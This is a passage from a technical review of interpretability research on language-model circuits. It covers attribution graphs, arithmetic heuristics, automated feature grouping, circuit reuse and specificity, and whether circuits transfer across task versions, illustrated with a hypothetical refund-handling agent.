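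Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules with a limited range. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Many such rules together favour 158, though no single neuron computes it. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching rules on average than those it got right, so a lack of rules does not explain the errors. On the prompts it got wrong, the rules raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

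Each rule applies within a specific range, so it already resembles a conditional regularity. Later work disagrees about whether a list of such rules is the best description. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku and showed how they build on one another. Around the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers in a few periodic patterns, like positions on several clocks, and that keeping only these patterns preserves much of the models' accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in an August 2025 review that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Many narrow rules in a graph may therefore be fragments of one general procedure, so an organization should be careful about concluding that its model has learned only special cases.

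Some of the addition features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which, with the journal's founding date, implies the year 1995, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998. This is causal evidence that a feature from one trace does the same job in a very different text. It is still unexplained how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add. A useful lesson would have to include that condition.

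When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

### Automating the grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, so studying thousands of them this way is impractical. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate the grouping of features by testing them on variations of the original prompt. A language model writes four or five short probes about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then sort the features by where they are most active. A feature that peaks on "Texas" in every probe joins a Texas group. A later-layer feature that peaks on small words just before "capital" joins a group that promotes "capital".

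Birardi and Paulo tested the groups with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. In each one, they suppressed the groups for one item, such as Ohio, and amplified the groups for another. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the correct one for the second item. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers.

| Question | Pairs | Groups from probe prompting | Random features |
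|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a fictional character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. The random features had the same chances, so the contrast is still convincing. Only Texas had a hand-annotated graph, so it was the only state where the automatic groups could be compared with human ones. The automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human groups did so for 38. The experiments show that the groups do what their labels suggest across many names in four fixed sentences, but they don't test what happens when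 the sentence changes.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model reads a short description of each feature and sorts the features into groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs. Human reviewers found such features in two of the other three, so this intermediate step appeared in 99 of the 100 graphs. Interventions confirmed that the groups affect the output, since suppressing them made the right answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

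Patel and colleagues then applied the method to 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A second language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top 10 and found two interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was planning ahead. In the other, about an Academy Award, groups for several award categories were active at once. Patel and colleagues support these two examples with the annotations and the model's continuations, but report no interventions like those on the capitals.

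This search finds surprising cases. Hollnagel and colleagues advise choosing events by frequency, which would instead mean, for example, taking a random sample of the 1,000 graphs and counting how often each mechanism appears. Those counts would also require accurate labels, and Patel and colleagues found that their labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure.

Researchers can also ignore the labels and count network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that biologists use to compare networks of genes. In a feedforward loop, for example, A influences C both directly and through B, as Dallas features influence "Austin" both directly and through Texas. In an informal, unreviewed count, each of the 99 public graphs examined had more of these loops than expected by chance, whatever the task, but the count included no interventions. The refund shop would learn little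 from a pattern this common, because it appears both when the model names a capital and when it refuses a dangerous request.

### Merging graphs

In the August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They note that general accounts, such as the periodic patterns in addition, often come from studying many related prompts together. Future methods might automate this by merging the graphs of many prompts, which the review lists as an open question, or by training new kinds of replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

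To merge two graphs, researchers have to decide which features in the two graphs play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A researcher can group all the features that promote "during" by hand, but then how much two graphs appear to share depends partly on how broad the group is.

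## Counting which parts recur across inputs

Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are easier to compare across prompts than features grouped by hand, because head 21 in layer 9 is the same part of the model on every prompt. A researcher can extract a circuit for each of many prompts and count how often each part appears. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks and five models, and checked whether the parts that recur on one task differ from those that recur on others.

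### Reuse within a task

The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the IOI sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each model and task, Li and Subramani extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts and kept 200 others for testing. Each per-input circuit consisted of the K% of units (either components or single neurons) with the highest attribution scores.

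They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply a difference in activity by a gradient, but RelP calculates the gradient with modified rules that, for example, treat the attention pattern as fixed.

From the per-input circuits they built a consensus circuit, S_P, which contains every unit that appears in at least P% of them. Reuse@P is the average share of a per-input circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

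Reuse@P = average over prompts of (units in both the prompt's circuit and S_P) / (units in the prompt's circuit).

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, f, g} and {a, h, i, j}. At P = 50%, a unit must appear in at least two of the four circuits, so S_P is {a, b, c}. It covers 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the circuits, so reuse, the average of these fractions, is 56%. At P = 100%, only a remains, and reuse is 25%. The 56% average does not show that the fourth prompt's circuit shares only one unit with the others.

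At K = 10% and P = 50%, median component reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. Median neuron reuse was 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. If every circuit were a random tenth of the model, almost no unit would appear in half of 1,000 circuits and reuse would be zero, so even the neurons recur more than chance predicts. Stricter thresholds lower all the figures. At P = 100%, mean component reuse with EAP-IG was 38.5%, and neuron reuse was effectively zero from P = 85% upward.

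Some of the component reuse follows from the small number of components. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit at K = 10% has 24 components, and on addition nearly all of them were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22. When EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks above attention heads, high reuse is certain regardless of what the prompts have in common.

### Whether a recurring circuit belongs to its task

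A part can recur without mattering to the answer. To test this, Li and Subramani set the output of the whole consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on the test prompts. They compared this with the accuracy after disabling an equally large random set of other units of the same types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

If a model scores 90% normally, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

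A part can also matter to a task only because it matters to every task. Li and Subramani therefore disabled the circuits of the other five tasks as well:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit − average drop from disabling another task's circuit.

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points, and the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition. The table gives the results at K = 10% and P = 50%. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means.

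| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The RelP components made up most of each per-input circuit, yet disabling them did little more damage than disabling a random set, so components can be reused across inputs without being important. Whether the EAP-IG components are necessary is harder to judge in the Gemma models, because the circuit includes so many MLP blocks that too few remain for a random set of the same make-up. The specificity gaps don't depend on that comparison, and they stayed similar when Li and Subramani replaced the components' activity with an average instead of zero.

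### Why coarse parts recur and fine parts are specific

If addition and a science question use different neurons in the same MLP block, both component circuits include the block, and the two tasks appear to share a part. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the consensus circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also examined the other three, which are attention heads. One mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI, which suggests a general procedure for picking out the words that matter.

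Neurons have the opposite problem. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 belongs only in the circuits for sums in that range, so it will miss a 50% threshold even if its behavior is perfectly regular. Low reuse can therefore mean that a task has many conditional regularities instead of one general one. The count alone can't distinguish this from noise in the attribution scores.

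SAE features might be a good compromise, and Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma-2-2B. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for the same model's neurons and at least 91% for its components on every task. Most of the advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Features were about as specific as neurons, and their consensus circuits were about a tenth the size of the neurons' circuits. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it covers one model.

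The IOI result in this experiment shows that counting recurring features can pick out ones the model doesn't need for the task. When they disabled the 256 features in the consensus circuit, the model still chose the right name every time. When they instead disabled the top tenth of features for each sentence separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. Part of the difference between the two results must come from the second intervention removing at least four times as many features.

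### Disagreement between methods and over training

EAP-IG and RelP often produced different circuits for the same task, and the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For component circuits, the overlap between the two methods on the same task averaged 0.23. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP.

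The methods may disagree partly because they estimate opposite directions of patching. In this study, RelP estimated whether a part is enough to restore the answer, and EAP-IG estimated whether the part is necessary for it. An organization that received one of these circuits would have to know which of the two was estimated.

Reuse also changes while a model learns. Li and Subramani extracted component circuits from ten stages in the training of OLMo-2-1B, whose intermediate versions are public, using a strict threshold of P = 95%. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, and for addition it stayed between 7 and 19% through most of the main training phase. The model could hardly add at that point, and its accuracy on ARC and the colour questions was also near chance. In a final phase on selected data, accuracy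 on the colour questions jumped from 38% to 98% and reuse rose to between 30 and 33%, but reuse on IOI dropped to 7%. A high reuse score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the task.

### Studies that find a shared core

Other researchers start from parts with a recognizable function and check whether those parts recur. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model's accuracy depends so much on how a request is worded. On one antonym task, accuracy varied by a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing.

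One study looked for lexical task heads, which are attention heads whose output names the task. It converted each head's output into scores for words, as the model does with the residual stream after its last layer. Given "The capital city of Japan is", head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives high scores to words such as "cities". It does the same when the prompt contains only examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On average over 17 simple tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared both when the prompt gave instructions and when it gave only examples.

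The criteria were loose. A head qualified on a prompt if one of its ten highest-scoring words was on a list of words describing the task, and it qualified for a style of prompt if it did so on 10% of the prompts in that style. Two styles can therefore share a head whose top words include a task word only occasionally in either. Yang and colleagues counted only prompts that the model answered correctly.

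Their interventions are stronger evidence than the overlap. They took the heads' average activity from one style of prompt and added it, at varying strength, to a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions raised accuracy about as much as activity from examples. Activity from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect, although related tasks use some of the same heads. The two styles therefore share the signal in those heads as well as the heads themselves.

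Yang and colleagues then compared successes with failures, as Hollnagel and colleagues recommend for human work. On prompts the model got wrong, fewer lexical task heads were active and their output was weaker on average. Strengthening these heads repaired some failures. This is closer to a usable lesson than a list of recurring heads, because it identifies a difference between good and bad outcomes.

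In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for a common core in attribution graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B. Their graphs trace the score of a probe instead of the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a text is toxic, from the model's internal activity. Each graph shows which features made the property detectable on one prompt.

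The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but over 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues describe this as many circuits with one core. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, partly because a feature that is almost never active can't predict much, so choosing the best predictors already favoured features that recur. Also, if a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, one that is 20 times as common is still missing from 80% of them.

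Some of the most frequent features marked the kind of text. One was present in 87 of 100 sentiment cases, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Another appeared in the reasoning graphs of 71 prompts and in none of the comparison graphs. It responded to pairs of alternatives such as "formal or casual", and may reflect how the compilers worded the reasoning questions. Counting recurring parts in an agent's refund work could similarly turn up features that mark a text as a refund request.

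The core also doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. When Palit and colleagues disabled the features that appeared in the toxicity graphs but not in the next-word graphs, the probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word never changed.

Two further studies bear on whether different circuits share a part. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. The overlap was greatest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and declined as lower-ranked ones were included. A small shared core like this can exist even when average reuse among neurons is low. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse structure from the prompt. Searches with different types of relation selected different heads, but the selections repeatedly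 included a common component that also worked for other types.

### The same head in a different job

A part that appears in every circuit may still do different things in different circuits. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model must say either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. The facts stay the same, so any change in the model's processing comes from the instruction.

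The researchers nudged the output of one attention head up and down and measured the response further along:

influence = (response to the upward nudge − response to the downward nudge) / (2 × size of the nudge).

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, an early head influenced a later one by 0.011 when the question was about the path and by 0.024 when it was about the direct arrow. Its influence on another head rose from −0.015 to slightly above zero. The pattern of influence also changed in four larger models.

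Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the internal state of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. The instruction asked about one fact, but adding a fixed direction to the model's activity made it read a different one, and the same heads then responded to that other fact. They also described how a later head responds to an earlier one in each state, and used these descriptions to predict the result of a separate intervention. The description for the right state had a 53.6% smaller squared error than the average of the two descriptions in Gemma, and a 5.0% smaller one in Qwen. The difference measures how much accuracy a description loses when it leaves out the conditions it holds under. That loss was small in Qwen, and the influence measurements followed only three heads and one later point in the stream.

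### Circuit stability and generalization

If a model handles all versions of a task in the same way, it might be expected to cope better with new versions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measure. It avoids the choice of K by keeping a score for every edge, which Sun calls a soft circuit:

c(e) = average change in the performance measure when edge e is disabled.

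Sun divides a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and compares the circuits by Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two circuits rank all edges in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Stability is the average correlation between the circuits of two subtasks drawn at random, with common subtasks drawn more often. If the task can be divided in several ways, stability is the lowest of the resulting averages.

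Sun tested Gemma-2-2b on 64 addition subtasks, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits for the two numbers. With circuits treated as equivalent at a correlation of 0.6 or higher, the subtasks formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number fell into one group and those with a longer second number into another. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

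The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one group, and most of the separate groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79.

Using the same circuits across inputs isn't always desirable. Sun gave another model, phi-1.5, logical expressions with and without brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets change nothing, but the model used different circuits for the two forms and its performance fell by 40% when brackets were added. In expressions that combine "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer, so it was appropriate that the model again used different circuits, and its performance was steadier. A researcher therefore has to know in advance which differences between inputs should matter. This is easy for arithmetic and logic, but few organizations could list those differences for all the requests an agent receives.

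In Sun's third case, asking two models to reason step by step about sports questions raised both their accuracy and their stability. The subtasks were random fifths of one dataset, so the result shows that the estimated circuits varied less between samples, not that they stayed the same under different conditions.

All three cases are correlations, and Sun acknowledges that they cover few tasks and models. In the addition case, the number of digits changes both the prompt and the difficulty, and either could affect both the circuit and the accuracy. Rank correlation also ignores how strong the edges are. If three edges have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in one subtask and 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 in another, the correlation is 1, yet Yang and colleagues found that weak activity in the right heads went along with wrong answers.

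A more direct test supports part of the claim. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) measures how strongly models engage their circuit for sums in digits on each problem in words. Accuracy was near zero when they hardly engaged it and higher but far from perfect when they did, so using the circuit was close to necessary for success on these problems but not sufficient. Patching confirmed the relation, which held only if the models could solve the sums in digits to begin with.

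Researchers have also begun to use circuit similarity to study generalization in other settings. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) disables each attention head in small transformers, measures how much accuracy drops on two related tasks, and relates the similarity of the drops between tasks to how well the models handle longer inputs. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) uses only models' weights to rank them by expected accuracy on unfamiliar data. It distinguishes between failures where the circuit for one class changes between settings and failures where the circuits for different classes become alike. These correspond roughly to losses of consistency and specificity, so a reuse score could detect only one of them.

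### What a reuse score would tell the refund shop

Suppose the shop from the earlier example extracts a circuit for each of 1,000 refunds, 900 for orders from its own website and 100 for orders from other sellers. Each circuit has 20 components. Ten of them appear in all 1,000 circuits, another ten only in the website cases, and a different ten only in the other sellers' cases. At P = 50%, the consensus circuit contains the ten common components and the ten for the website. Reuse is 100% for the website cases and 50% for the rest, so the overall score is

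0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

The agent handles refunds in two ways, even though the reuse score is 95%. Half of the circuit for other sellers' orders is missing from the consensus, and the agent may make its mistakes on those orders. If the shop calculated reuse separately for each kind of order, both scores would be 100%, with a different circuit for each. That would be a conditional regularity, but the shop could find it this way only if it already suspected that the seller matters.

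To explain the skipped lookups, the shop would also need circuits from refunds where the agent did look up the order. Components that recur only in the skipped cases would be the best candidates for a cause, and the shop could test them by changing their activity in both kinds of case. The research so far gives little idea of what the shop would find by counting, because Li and Subramani included no multi-step tasks and no models above 4 billion parameters.

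## Testing a circuit on changed versions of its task

Researchers run a circuit on changed versions of its task to find out whether it still works on other kinds of prompts, which counting recurring parts doesn't show. An early test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which works by detecting the name that occurs twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences in which the indirect object also occurs more than once, so detecting the repeated name should no longer give the answer. The circuit still generalized well, and the model reused all of the circuit's components, adding only some input edges.

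That study covered one task in one small model. Two larger studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One reports that a model can use different mechanisms for versions of the same task, and the other reports that circuits can look different and still do the same thing.

### 136 pairs of task versions

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Seven versions were IOI sentences, five were addition problems, and three asked the model to continue a repeating sequence of names. The other 17 tested entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. They compared only versions that differ in one respect, such as list length or wording. In one IOI version, "Person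 X" and "Person Y" replace Mary and John.

For each version, they applied EAP-IG to 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and measured faithfulness on 200 other prompts. To test transfer from version i to version j, they compared two circuits on the same prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness on j of the circuit found on j − faithfulness on j of the circuit found on i.

Some shortfall would arise by chance, because 200 prompts give only an estimate of the circuit's score. To measure this variation, the researchers drew two random resamples of a version's test prompts, compared the circuit's scores on them, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the noise floor at the difference that 95% of these comparisons stayed below. A transfer counted as a failure if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors. The median floor was 0.056.

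| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that one task.

Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters gave this result in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on the sentences with letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the sentences with names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

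In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall exceeds the noise floor by only 0.02 or less. One pair also shows a problem with the measure, which counts a transferred circuit as a failure for scoring lower even when its score is closer to the full model's score of 1. When Qwen has to name the third item in a list, the circuit found on those prompts scores 1.08, and the circuit transferred from the eighth-item prompts scores 0.96.

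### Why transfer can fail in only one direction

Changing the item's position also produced one of the largest shortfalls. On prompts that ask Qwen for the eighth of eight items, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93 and the circuit for the first item only 0.27. On prompts about the first item, the eighth-item circuit scored 1.22, higher than the first-item circuit's 0.80. (Rai and colleagues write that the first-item circuit scores 0.93 on its own prompts, but their detailed results give 0.80.) The circuits also became less alike as the positions moved apart, with an edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

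Rai and colleagues offer two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one version may include everything the other version needs, plus more. For example, if finding the first item takes steps A and B, and finding the eighth takes A, B and C, a circuit with all three steps works for both. Or the two mechanisms may be distinct but share some parts.

Their tables also suggest that circuit discovery may sometimes work badly. In Qwen, the circuit from three-item lists scored only 0.41 on three-item prompts. Circuits from six other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the same prompts, high enough to count as transferring. The three-item circuit also fell far short on every other length. These six pairs therefore count as one-way transfer, although a single poor circuit could explain them without any change of mechanism.

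### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset contains two mechanisms and the researcher doesn't know it. They mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts, extracted one circuit from the mixture, and measured its faithfulness on each task separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
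|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are each nearly useless on the other task's prompts, so the model uses largely different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly a combination of the other two, with 28% of its edges found in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

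Averaging makes this possible, because an edge that matters for only half of the prompts can still rank among the top 5%. Llama has roughly a million edges, so the top 5% includes about 50,000. The faithfulness test checks whether the circuit contains enough to do each task, and edges that only the other task needs don't necessarily lower the score. A circuit with high faithfulness could therefore contain one mechanism or several separate ones.

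The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with EAP-IG, and for the one pair they tested by patching edges directly. With the simpler EAP method, it held for seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mainly covered addition.

A circuit can cover a second mechanism even when fewer than half of the examples use it. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for a mixture of IOI sentences and sequence completion was 88% as faithful as a dedicated IOI circuit when IOI sentences made up 30% of the mixture, and equally faithful when they made up 40%. Rai and colleagues warn that discovery may recover only part of a mechanism if few examples use it. An organization could therefore miss a common second mechanism because the circuit includes it without separating it from the first, or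 miss a rare one because the circuit lacks some of its parts.

### Sentence templates and new batches of prompts

The wording of a prompt can also change the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that presented one task in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found that templates changed the circuits for IOI and a number-comparison task, and in Pythia-160M. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

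Circuits can also change when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same template. Wu and colleagues trace part of this instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over its blends of the two prompts by the total change in activity, but most of that change may occur in a single step from one blend to the next. Their own method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that actually took place in that step:

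EAP-IG score = total change in activity × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in activity during the step)

Suppose the activity rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradients are 0.2 and 2.0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.1. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, giving 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38. Its result is lower because the large gradient applied to only a small part of the change. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four batches of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with comparable faithfulness.

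Circuits within each group of templates were similar, so ordinary variation between prompts cannot easily explain why the two groups were almost completely separate. But overlap only measures whether the method selected the same edges, and different edges may perform the same function.

### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. Only the frequency of the words changes between versions. The researchers divided lowercase words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text, and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew from all four bands, favoring common words.

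They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and each of five conditions, they generated three separate datasets and extracted a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits. Their discovery method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes an edge if replacing its activity with activity from an altered prompt barely changes the output.

The circuits at first appeared to specialize by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, they kept 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Only 27% of the edges in a circuit from this model appeared in all five conditions.

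In the repeated extractions from Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.366, while circuits from different datasets in the same band averaged only 0.385. The gap was small in all five models (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable. A researcher with one circuit per band would have seen the low overlap between bands, but could not have known that overlap within a band was almost as low.

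Makou and colleagues attribute this variation to redundancy in the model. If either of two routes can perform the task, ACDC removes one and then has to keep the other, and slightly different prompts can change which one it keeps. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of the band's circuits. Yet when a circuit was tested on another dataset from the same band, it kept 99.0 to 101.7% of its accuracy on average, depending on the model.

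The researchers then looked for a core shared across the five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges present in all five kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit, both in this model and in the next three smaller ones. So an edge can be useful in every condition even though ACDC doesn't always select it.

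They also added each band's own edges to the strict core and compared the gains:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own condition.

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, so the efficiency was 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found in only one condition. But the reported gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they attribute most of that gap to edges shared by several conditions. The gains therefore seem to measure the effect of adding all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core.

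In a separate experiment that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers patched the residual stream at the last word of one prompt into another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. Word frequency did have one real effect, which was to make the prediction settle in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

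### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

A circuit's accuracy also depends on which edges the researcher leaves active. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry activity from the clean prompt. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them, edge-level evaluation keeps three and source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

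According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the source level or more coarsely. In their own experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of 0.12 with edge-level evaluation, and source-level evaluation raised this by 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The strict core lacks many of the edges the task needs, so these figures show how well source-level evaluation can hide missing parts. The scores of published circuits are not necessarily inflated by as much.

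The same distinction matters for the 2024 IOI study. A circuit that keeps every component but gains input edges is fully reused at the component level, though it has changed at the edge level. An organization that wants to block a behaviour by disabling a head may need only the component-level result. It needs the edge-level result if it wants to interrupt one connection without disrupting the head's other functions.

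### A control with two known routes

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two procedures. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both procedures. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. So the researchers knew before they extracted any circuits that these six models used different parts for the two procedures.

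The circuit tests showed the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated datasets for the same procedure had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different procedures. Each circuit was 99.9% accurate on its own procedure but 57.7% accurate on the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Edges specific to one procedure did not help on the other.

The control shows that the method can detect a clean separation between attention heads and MLP blocks in a small model. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the method would detect mechanisms that compete inside a large pretrained model. They state several other limits:

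- Depending on the model, the copying experiment could reliably detect only an own-band advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.
- ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions in the text at once. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test could miss it.
- The circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the test cannot detect specialized features inside a component.

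The main experiment did find a small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues think it comes from the way they disabled edges, because it disappeared when they set the activity to zero. But zeroing left almost no accuracy to compare in the three largest models. When they replaced the activity with an average, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A small real difference between bands therefore remains possible.

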